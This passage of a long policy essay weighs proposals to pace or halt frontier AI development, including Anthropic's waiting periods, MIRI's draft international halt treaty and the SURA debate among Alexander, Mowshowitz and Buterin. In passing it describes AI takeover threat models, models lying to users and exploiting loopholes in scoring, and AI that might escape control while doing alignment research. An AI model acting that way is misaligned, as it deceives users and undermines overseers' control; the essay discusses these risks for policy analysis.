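Six weeks could shrink to two or three days because Anthropic postponed one training run and kept working on other things. Its researchers can use the time to find better training methods with smaller experiments. For example, if the large run would have taken 90 days, and in the six weeks they find a way to get the same result with a quarter less computation, the run would take about 68 days. The model would then arrive about 20 days late instead of 42. Researchers can also keep improving existing models and using them to help with research. So even if the next flagship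 is a few weeks late, the dangerous capabilities may arrive almost on time through improvements to existing models.

Amodei says the smaller research projects will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. This need not contradict Lifland, because Amodei is talking about when his company's next model will be ready, and Lifland is talking about when dangerous capabilities will exist.

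The 14-day wait has a larger effect in Lifland's model because it applies to every new AI model and withholds the most useful research assistant. He calls it "non-negligible". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less impressed. He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI from taking control of the world. If all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, humanity would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He chose both assumptions to favour Amodei and suspects six generations is far too many.

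The assumption that progress stops during the wait is very generous. Suppose instead that each new model makes research twice as fast as the last one did. In the 14-day wait, researchers working at the old speed do what would have taken them 7 days with the new model, so each wait delays them by 7 days and six waits would delay them by 42. If each model made research only 10% faster, a wait would delay them by little more than a day. In general, a wait of L days causes a delay of L × (1 − 1/s) days, where s is how many times faster research would go with the new model. The rule causes the most delay when each model speeds up research enormously, which is also when Amodei is most worried about recursive self-improvement.

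Häggström would object whatever the exact number. He writes that he would normally be grateful for three extra months of life, but that Amodei could instead abandon the project of building something that might kill everyone. After the September essay, he compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After the second essay, he changed the figure to 85 and said the driver should stop. He also complains that Amodei won't adopt the 60 to 90 days until his competitors have to do the same. In his view, someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever other people do.

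Amodei would reject the comparison because he thinks companies learn how to make AI safe as they build it, whereas a driver in fog learns nothing about the canyon by going a little slower. That is a fair reply to the demand to stop, but it does not explain why 14 days is long enough to learn much from a new model.

### How much time alignment needs

The delays look short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September slowing down would gain. On Lifland's estimates, the waiting period he wants in law would gain between two and five months, and the one Anthropic has adopted would gain a few weeks. In both cases, full automation of AI research would be delayed by roughly the length of one waiting period. If that pattern held for longer periods, which is only a guess, gaining a year would require companies to wait about a year before using each new model for capabilities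 research.

Amodei proposes other ways to make up the difference. An agency could lengthen the waiting period, the government could block a training run, and coordination with China might allow everyone to go more slowly. But each depends on a decision that nobody has made yet, and he has not published an estimate of the total delay his five principles would bring.

Lifland thinks that only many years of slowdown would make the risk very small, and he does not believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI. The two men are partly discussing different targets. Amodei claimed that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk. Two years of work that cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% would fit that description, but Lifland could still say that 5% is far too high. In November, however, Amodei wrote that the right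 choices can make the risks "very small", which is also Lifland's target. Lifland infers that Amodei expects to achieve this with little help from other countries, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright.

They also disagree about how much AI can help. The companies hope to use AI to speed up alignment research, so that a year of work achieves what used to take several. Lifland has taken these plans into account, and calls them "nebulous". The researchers would be relying on models whose own alignment is in question, so people would have to check the work. A short delay could help a lot if they can check it quickly. Otherwise, the models will produce ideas faster than anyone can safely use them, and alignment will take about as long as people need to judge the work.

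Neither man measures how quickly alignment research is progressing towards a method that would work for superintelligence, and doing so would be difficult because nobody has a superintelligence to test. If governments follow Lifland and he is wrong, the world loses some years of benefits, whereas governments that mistakenly follow Amodei will discover the error only after time has run out. That is a reason to write a law whose delays an agency can extend, as Amodei's would allow, and to start building the means for a longer slowdown before anyone is certain of needing it.

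### Limiting research or blocking models

People who favour pacing disagree about what a law should restrict. Amodei wants the government to block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability unless their safety and security have improved to match. Lifland and his colleagues think it more promising to cap the computing power that a company may use for AI research and development. One of their posts has the blunt title *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.)

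This reflects two ideas of what pacing is for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed". By that definition, a policy succeeds if the dangerous models arrive later. Amodei cares more about whether companies are ready for them. Under his approach, a company that improved its safeguards quickly might hardly slow down, while one that could not show its model was safe might have to wait for years. If applied strictly enough, his rule would amount to a pause for any company that failed it.

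Deciding who has failed would be hard. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. But he sees "many huge problems" with the arrangement, and says that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of the science. An official with no agreed test to point to would have to tell a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that its evidence was not good enough, and the company would have a strong incentive to argue.

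A cap on computing power avoids much of that argument, since an inspector can count chips without settling whether a model is aligned. But Amodei concedes that limits on what goes into AI development may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express. For example, a company might claim that it was using its research chips to serve customers. Better algorithms would also let companies do more research under the same cap, so the limit would have to fall over time. And a cap would slow careful companies as much as reckless ones unless it exempted safety research, and then someone would have to decide what counts.

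The cap on chips currently seems the better way to slow AI down, because it does not depend on tests that nobody has yet made reliable. A power to block particular models would still be useful alongside it, since a company could build something dangerous with the chips it is allowed.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's voluntary delays raise the same problem on a small scale. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside the company would know that the six-week delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

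The one piece of evidence from before the essay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its share sale. Among the risks to investors, Anthropic said it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A company can face legal consequences for a false statement in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic really did postpone something. But the filing date means that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a step towards his principles. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors, which supports Amodei's claim that they have a downside.

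The 14-day rule is harder to check from outside because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, when their training is finished, and whether a project is capabilities research or safety research. The last distinction is often unclear. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful.

Embedded evaluators could help with all of this. With an employee's access, they could see the training schedule, check which projects used a new model in its first two weeks, and question doubtful cases. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to pacing, and he is right that without them the public has to take the company's word. To be convincing, they would need to be free to publish what they found, even if Anthropic disliked it.

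An agreement between countries would be harder to verify, because a government is unlikely to give foreign evaluators free access to its laboratories. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore need inspectors inside the buildings or monitoring equipment on the chips. An international halt would need many of the same verification methods, so even a government that wanted only Amodei's slower pace would have reason to start developing them now.

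## The case that Anthropic should demand an international halt

Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks of AI very small. MIRI, which has worked on the problem longer than anyone, thinks no company knows how to build superintelligence safely, so being careful will not be enough. The campaigners' case for a halt starts from that claim, although some of their arguments depend only on the weaker premise that a one in ten chance of extinction is too high.

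### Why MIRI thinks careful developers would fail too

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would lead to human extinction if anyone built it "using anything remotely like current techniques". MIRI's governance team restates the reasons more briefly in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

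Developers train a model instead of writing it, so its behaviour depends on as many as trillions of numbers. Nobody can work out from these numbers why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation, and nobody can edit them to give it a chosen goal. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. If a system far more capable than people had goals that left out human survival, it might kill everyone deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of something else it was doing.

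Scher and colleagues support this with the failures of existing models. Users can still trick frontier models into producing forbidden output, and models lie to users and exploit loopholes in how their work is scored, despite developers' efforts to prevent all of this. These failures show that present training is unreliable, but not that it would be fatal. To argue that it would be, MIRI claims that the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. Aircraft became safe because investigators learned from crashes, but MIRI does not expect anyone to survive the first comparable failure of AI. A careful company would therefore have to succeed at the first attempt, relying on tests of weaker systems.

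Amodei's best reply is that this argument tacitly assumes a powerful AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of his January essay, answers that this is a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption. Scher and colleagues may not need it, because a model with dozens of motives could still care too little about human survival. But if models pick up humanlike motives from human writing, as Amodei says, some concern for people is more likely to be among them. The risk is therefore lower if his observation holds for much stronger models, which nobody can yet test.

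Scher and colleagues also doubt Anthropic's hope that AI could do much of the alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on. The plan needs a period when models are capable enough to help but not to escape control. Such a period may exist, and today's models may already be in it, but Scher and colleagues call it irresponsible to stake everything on that.

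They argue that readers can support a halt without accepting the book's conclusion. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that governments strictly regulate nuclear power to prevent accidents hundreds of times less likely. They also cite Amodei, who has put the odds of a civilisation-wide disaster at between 10% and 25%. Few people would board an aircraft with those odds, even though such a disaster need not mean extinction.

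Even if the risk is high, a halt may not be the best response. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critic of the book's message puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 1–40% and recommends "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little. To persuade that critic, MIRI would have to show that a halt is achievable enough to deserve priority over the other measures.

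### What the draft agreement would ban

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. The two governments would form its executive council, which could add members later and would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day.

The main limits are on how much computation developers use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

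| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

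The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting computation instead. They call all these numbers guesses that negotiators should revise.

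People could keep using existing models, so Anthropic could keep selling its current versions of Claude, but it could not train a more capable general successor.

The draft dates from November 2025, and its leniency towards existing models may be outdated. It warns that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Amodei wrote ten months later that AI was already drastically speeding up its own development. A halt agreed now might therefore have to be more intrusive than the one MIRI designed.

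### Chips, research and enforcement

Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move within 120 days to a declared site that inspectors could visit.

The size of the exempt cluster follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where training becomes illegal.

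Better algorithms would invalidate this calculation, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research, which is the most controversial part of their plan. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and someone could then train it in a week on unmonitored chips. A single breakthrough could make this possible sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress.

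The ban would cover research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips. Specialised systems, such as those for drug discovery, would be exempt. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 such researchers. They also propose asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

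If a country cheated, the others would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, a member state could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

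Countries that refused to join would face the same threat. They could not buy AI chips or chipmaking machines, members would be encouraged to spy on them, and a member could attack a project trying to build superintelligence even if its government had never agreed to the ban. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less harsh toward non-members, and India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think the world can survive a few exceptions for nuclear weapons but not one for superintelligence. That fits their view of the danger, but a government that did not share this view would see the ban only as a threat from two superpowers.

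The rules are weakest against the superpowers. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so China and the United States could each block one on their own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and, ultimately, on its ability to attack the other's data centres. Whether anyone could verify the agreement well enough is a separate, difficult question.

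The halt would last until the world could proceed safely, potentially for decades. One possible condition for ending it is a years-long record of success in alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and give up America's technological lead, and that governments could abuse their new powers, but they consider the present course worse. A private company might build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is reasonable, but it does not address this risk, because his own company could be the one in control.

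### What the campaigners ask for

MIRI's draft is the most detailed plan for a halt, but ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had already drafted a treaty for a global moratorium in 2023. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that draws on his treaty, describes a simpler system with two thresholds. Governments would forbid the development of human-level general AI above the higher threshold, regulate models between the two, and leave models below the lower one alone. An international body would update the higher threshold as algorithms improved.

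ControlAI now wants a coalition of countries to prevent the development of superintelligence "at home and abroad". PauseAI's demand is broader. It covers all frontier development, so Anthropic would have to stop making Claude more advanced.

It is less clear what these groups want from Anthropic in particular. In its June post correcting the headlines about a pause, ControlAI made no direct request of the company. It told everyone else to judge Anthropic by its actions and its "unequivocal statements", and compared the company's public relations to the tobacco industry's. This implies that ControlAI would like a plain statement and a firm commitment, but expects neither. A critic in *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, an online discussion of the company's strategy, complains more specifically that Anthropic is at last using its political influence, but to secure a lead over China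 instead of a global moratorium.

Campaigners responded quickly to Anthropic's statements in June. Alex Amadori of ControlAI wrote that *Policy on the AI Exponential* did not address catastrophic risks at all, because governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment, and to do so globally. Amodei has since met half of this objection by proposing a law in November that would let the government block training as well as release, though only in the United States.

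ControlAI also predicted in June that Amodei might say less in public against a pause, but that the companies would change little about what they did. The first part was wrong, since in November he called a pause undesirable. The second is arguable, because Anthropic delayed a training run and adopted a waiting period, though both measures are small compared with what ControlAI wants.

Replies from MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI to the September and November essays are hard to find. Häggström and Lifland, who don't speak for any of the three groups, both responded to the November essay and thought it far too weak. Lifland cites MIRI's draft as one example of the kind of international deal he wants.

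### Whether Anthropic has a special duty to speak

Anthropic's support for a halt would matter even though many people already call for one, because the company has knowledge that campaigners lack. Its staff see what new models can do before the public does, and legislators cannot repeat their experiments. According to ControlAI, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, has called allowing recursive self-improvement the "ultimate risk". Advocates of a halt argue that if the people closest to the technology think the danger is that serious, they have a duty to say what governments should do about it.

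A call for a halt would also be more credible because it would go against Anthropic's commercial interest. Politicians expect campaigners to warn of danger, but they don't expect a company to ask for a ban on its next product. Milder statements don't have this advantage. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale.

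Even a call for a halt might look partly self-interested. MIRI's draft would let companies keep their existing models, so a halt would keep Anthropic near the top of the market. But its shareholders presumably invested because they expected much better models than the ones it sells today, and they would lose a great deal.

The third part of the argument is that people treat Anthropic's reluctance as evidence that a halt is unnecessary. Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe made this complaint in a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that when they asked people to support a stop, they often heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. They had also heard Amodei's description of a moratorium as an extreme position "over and over again". In their experience, arguing for a stop gets easier whenever a leader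 or important employee of an AI company speaks more clearly.

Some evidence suggests that people listen to insiders. Alberto says that safety concerns went mainstream after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned from Anthropic in September. But AI agents had also hacked several organisations in the preceding months, so his resignation can't be the only cause. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support.

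Anthropic's best reply is that a duty to speak only requires it to say what it believes. It has already spoken publicly on policy. It endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of the AI companies published in July, and Amodei, Clark and Kaplan all signed it, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Campaigners value Amodei's inside knowledge, but he has concluded from it that a halt would be a mistake, and they can't reasonably treat his expertise as decisive only when he agrees with them.

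Advocates of a halt can, however, ask governments to give Amodei's opposition less weight. Someone who thought AI development should stop would be unlikely to found an AI company, and might well leave one, as Coxon did. The leaders of these companies are therefore mostly people who already thought that building AI was defensible. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a leader who disagreed would give governments stronger evidence. Amodei's inside knowledge also creates a duty, which he could fulfil without changing his mind by publishing his estimate of the risk with and without the measures he proposes. Governments could then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

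### The argument from candour

Leahy and Gabe were mainly criticizing people who want AI development to stop but do not say so. These people think a stop would be wonderful but is politically impossible, so they campaign for something more achievable, such as safety tests. They worry that if they admit to wanting a stop, politicians will not take them seriously on the tests, so they keep quiet about it while taking care never to say anything strictly false.

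Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because he knows his silence will mislead people. They also think it is self-defeating. Suppose ten experts advise a minister and seven privately want a halt, but each of the seven will say so only after three others have. If any three spoke, the other four would follow, but nobody goes first. The minister hears ten people recommend safety tests, concludes that only cranks want a halt, and rules it out. The experts then take his decision as proof that they were right to be realistic.

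Leahy and Gabe propose that respected organisations be the first to announce that in a sane world all progress towards human-level general AI would stop. Safety researchers at the AI companies would repeat this publicly, followed by the company leaders who believe it. Everyone could then work openly on a plan for a halt. Leahy and Gabe admit that people who speak out will suffer for it at first, but think that speaking out together would gain far more time than any company's safety policy could.

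Readers of the essay objected strongly to the word "lying". One pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, so long as he doesn't deny wanting $20. Another, who works in animal advocacy, said that social movements need both people who compromise and people who don't. These are good objections to the charge of lying, but the practical problem remains, because the minister in the example is badly informed even if none of his advisers has lied.

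Amodei does not fit the pattern, because he says a halt would be undesirable as well as infeasible. Leahy and Gabe claim that many leaders of AI companies privately admit that AI progress should stop in a saner world, but they don't name any, so their claim isn't evidence about him. One of their readers worried that the essay would encourage people to mistake genuine disagreement for secret dishonesty, and anyone who applied it to Amodei would be making that mistake.

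The argument applies better to anyone at Anthropic who would welcome a halt if other countries joined. Favaro and Clark came close to this position in June, when they wrote that slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it effectively. An employee who goes further, and privately thinks governments should negotiate a halt, isn't silent because he disagrees with the campaigners. He may have other reasons, such as loyalty or fear for his job, but politicians will keep underestimating support for a halt until people like him speak.

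The campaigners have a better argument against Amodei that does not assume he is hiding anything. He has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10–25%, but he also believes that the right choices would make the risks very small. These views are consistent if he expects some people to make the wrong choices. In that case, much of the danger comes from companies and governments he does not control, and an international halt is designed to restrain all of them.

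He can answer that his proposed law, export controls and the race to the top are also meant to restrain them, and that a halt would need far more cooperation from the same governments. This reply is fair if his measures would remove most of the risk. If they would only reduce it from, say, 20% to 10%, he would still accept a danger that Scher and colleagues think no government should tolerate, and he would need a better reason not to ask for more.

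### Whether Anthropic would also have to stop

The advocates disagree about what Anthropic should do while it waits for governments to act. Scher and colleagues stress that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the two countries without global enforcement, they estimate, would gain perhaps a couple of years. One company stopping would presumably gain less time. Leahy and Gabe ask people at the AI companies to state their beliefs, which they could do without giving up their jobs.

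Häggström thinks that Anthropic should stop developing AI unconditionally, whatever its competitors do, and raise the alarm as well. He thinks calling for a halt is not enough, because the company would still be building the technology it was warning about. Anthropic could call for a halt and keep working in the meantime, but governments might find the call more convincing if the company had already stopped.

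## Those who want a global pause but disagree about stopping alone

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop now, whatever its competitors do. Several people who want a worldwide pause as much as he does think this is bad advice, and they spent much of autumn 2026 arguing about it. They agree that governments should try to arrange a pause, but disagree about what careful companies and countries should do in the meantime and what happens if governments never arrange one.

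### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario about companies racing to build superintelligence. In July 2026 it released a sequel, Plan A, which proposes what the world should do instead. Scott Alexander was among those who worked on it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, called Plan A a "positive vision" and recommended reading it, though he did not endorse all of it.

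Lifland calls a slowdown negotiated between countries Plan A. He would also accept MIRI's draft agreement, which he calls Plan S, but he would pause AI research and development before countries agreed to either. If the talks failed, he would move to Plan B, in which the United States slowly resumes development and looks for ways to slow China down too. He wants to prevent anyone from building an AI that could end humanity until researchers know, with high confidence, how to build it safely.

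The talks use up time that Plan B would need. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and China keeps working during the negotiations. Five months of fruitless talks would leave seven months to develop AI carefully, and ten months would leave two. Lifland's plan therefore works best if negotiators can tell early whether China is willing to stop, or if the United States can slow China by other means.

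Lifland asks for a unilateral stop, at least at first, but he has decided in advance on the conditions for ending it. Alexander objects to people who ask for a unilateral stop without having decided what would end it.

### Alexander's case against SURA

Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI have long debated it. By SURA he means the belief that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". His full definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in a long reply, covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", Alexander's slang for taking the alignment problem seriously.

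Under SURA, such a company has a moral duty to stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. Its alignment-pilled employees should resign, including alignment researchers and those who think their employer is better than its rivals. An alignment-pilled country, perhaps a future United States, should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to continue. Lifland's plan resembles this last demand but doesn't fit the definition, because he has a plan for what to do if the race continues.

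Alexander divides the alternatives in two. His Plan A covers every strategy that works towards a global pause, including both of the agreements Lifland would accept. His Plan C covers everything else, and is what people would have to fall back on if no pause came. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a critic of Plan C, describes how it would work. The companies that care about alignment would race ahead of the ones that don't. When AI was about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would agree to pause among themselves, if more than one of them was still in front. They would put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before the other companies caught up.

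Alexander prefers a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so he expects many of the good outcomes to come from the fallback. He supports preparing for both, but an action can help one and harm the other. Public awareness, informed politicians and better verification technology make a global pause more likely. The fallback depends on the leading companies caring about alignment. If every company and employee who cares about it stops, only people who don't care will be left to develop advanced AI.

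A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates when this objection succeeds. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of agreeing on a global pause, and a pause would have a 90% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose also that a campaign for unilateral stops raises the chance of a pause to 20% but makes the fallback a quarter less likely to work.

| Chance that the fallback works | Chance of avoiding catastrophe without the campaign | Chance of avoiding catastrophe with the campaign |
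|---|---|---|
| 80%, reduced to 60% | 81% | 66% |
| 30%, reduced to 22.5% | 36% | 36% |
| 8%, reduced to 6% | 16% | 23% |

With these numbers, the campaign is a good idea only if the fallback works less than 30% of the time, and it is a bad mistake for someone who trusts the fallback. Other numbers would move that threshold, but people can still disagree about SURA solely because they disagree about the fallback.

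According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is very unlikely to succeed, at least under the conditions of Plan C; that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help the campaign for a pause.

### What a lead of 6 to 12 months could achieve

In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, Alexander said that "a really good Plan C+" has at least a 90% chance of working. He started from his estimate of a 25% chance of doom across every way the future might go. He reasoned that a really good version of this fallback would be a much better situation than he expects, so he put the risk there at a little less than half of 25%, or roughly 10–12%.

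His 90% applies only if the careful companies carry out the fallback very well, so it isn't a forecast of what will happen. But his overall risk of 25% implies that he also has a good deal of confidence in a more ordinary version. If a global pause had a 10% chance of happening and was certain to work, the other possibilities would still have to turn out well about 72% of the time to produce that 25%. In the example above, 72% is far beyond the point where campaigning for unilateral stops becomes harmful.

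Habryka found it "extremely wild" to think that anyone would solve alignment with an expected lead of 6 to 12 months. He also objected that a small group would be building the most powerful technology in history without anyone else's consent, and betting everything on the result. He would rather the United States risked war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Alexander answered that this choice arises only in the small fraction of cases where the American government takes alignment very seriously and China's does not.

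Six to twelve months is a short time. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down would gain a year or two, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The fallback depends on AI doing most of the alignment research. If AI made that research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be enough for work that now takes five years. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that success would look something like this: researchers would use a series of imperfect fixes to keep their models well behaved until the models could take over the research, and the models' good behaviour might then reinforce itself.

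They disagree about how likely this is. Alexander is hopeful partly because he thinks that models that learn to imitate people inherit some of their virtue. Mowshowitz considers this one of the worst claims in the essay. He says it implies that a model is virtuous when it has only learned to predict text, and that developers then corrupt it by rewarding it for completing tasks. He finds it easy to see how someone could put the chance of doom above 90%, though he does not claim to know that the fallback will fail. He thinks the imperfect fixes may not work even if researchers apply them well, and he doubts that the companies are competent enough to do so. A company that solved alignment might still do something disastrous with its AI. And Yudkowsky may be right that developers have to hit a very precise target on the first attempt, in which case an AI doing the research would probably overlook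 something essential.

Mowshowitz is harsher in *The Curve Bends You*, a report on an AI conference. He says alignment is among the hardest things to ask of an AI, even a well-meaning one, because each generation amplifies the mistakes of the one before. He thinks the plan is probably suicidal, and complains that some people still give it only a small chance, "e.g. 10%", of killing everyone. Alexander's estimate of the risk from a really good version of the plan is close to that 10%.

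Nobody has evidence that would settle the matter, since no AI has yet done alignment research on that scale. Mowshowitz has the better argument about virtue, because further training can change how a model behaves, whatever it learned from human writing. But his other points are only reasons to doubt the plan, and he admits to being very uncertain himself. If a reader shares his uncertainty and gives the fallback roughly an even chance, that estimate is still above the dividing line in the example. Alexander's conclusion can hold with a much lower estimate than his own, if he is right about how much harm SURA does.

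### Whether stopping does harm the fallback

Mowshowitz doubts that SURA does as much harm as Alexander thinks. He agrees with what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is the best outcome but is unlikely, so people should care about what happens without one. He also agrees that SURA would ruin that fallback if every careful company and employee followed it. But hardly anyone could bring that about. A researcher considering resignation decides only for herself, and Mowshowitz thinks the effect of her choice could be good or bad.

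If an Anthropic researcher resigns and tells journalists why, the company loses one employee, whom it can probably replace. Her warning may lead rival companies to take alignment more seriously, which the fallback requires. Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of SURA to help the fallback slightly on balance, though he isn't sure. Alexander thinks SURA would also make a global pause less likely, and Mowshowitz is more confident that this is wrong.

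If Anthropic stopped alone, the lead that the fallback depends on might pass to a company that cared less about alignment, and Anthropic could not regain it by hiring. Alexander's objection therefore applies much better to Häggström's demand than to individual resignations. Mowshowitz's point about small effects is a weak defence of that demand, because Anthropic is one of the few companies whose decision could change who is in front.

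Mowshowitz also has a moral objection. He thinks people need a "damn good reason" to go on building something that might kill everyone, and that "someone else would build it anyway" isn't one. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander compares working on frontier AI with using it, since users also support the companies. Mowshowitz finds the comparison appalling, because one person's subscription makes very little difference, while an engineer works directly on the dangerous thing. He says racing to superintelligence seems wrong in itself, but he doesn't judge acts only by rules and accepts that a large enough benefit might justify it. His objection therefore still depends on how well the fallback would work, because that largely determines the size of the benefit.

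The two men also disagree about how many people believe in SURA. Alexander says it has become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists, the overlapping communities in which much of the AI safety movement began. Mowshowitz says that even a mild version is a minority view and that the full version, with no plan for a continuing race, is rare. If he is right, Alexander is mostly arguing against a position his opponents don't hold. However, Häggström does hold the part about companies, which matters most for Anthropic.

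### Whether the careful companies deserve to win

Buterin defines SURA more narrowly, to mean that an employee who believes their company is recklessly building a world-ending technology should leave at once and tell the media and governments why. His definition includes nothing about countries or having no plan, so the position he defends is slightly different from the one Alexander attacks.

Buterin's main objection is to Plan C. He compares it with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering and jingoistic. Alexander's version sounds wiser and more reluctant, but Buterin thinks both amount in practice to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". He regrets this all the more because he has admired Alexander since he was a teenager.

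Buterin uses one of Alexander's own essays against him. In "Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons", Alexander distinguished methods that favour whoever is right from methods that work equally well for anyone. Logical debate favours whoever is right because true claims are easier to prove than false ones, whereas violence works just as well for bad people as for good ones. Buterin argues that a lead in AI is more like violence, since a reckless company or a dictator could use it as effectively as a careful company could. He also suspects that in most conflicts both sides have equally good grounds for believing they are right.

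A Chinese developer cannot tell whether an American company is racing to gain time for alignment or to dominate the world, so it has reason to race too. Plan C may therefore make a global pause harder to negotiate, just as Alexander says that SURA makes Plan C harder to carry out.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin on X. Alexander said he favoured bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one, but he denied that people should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender" when bargaining fails. For example, he wants countries to avoid war, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country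 to give up nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. He also votes for the American political party he considers the lesser of two evils.

Pace, who works on LessWrong, thinks these comparisons leave out what is wrong with the race. In one of his own comparisons, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and the company's own staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay at the company.

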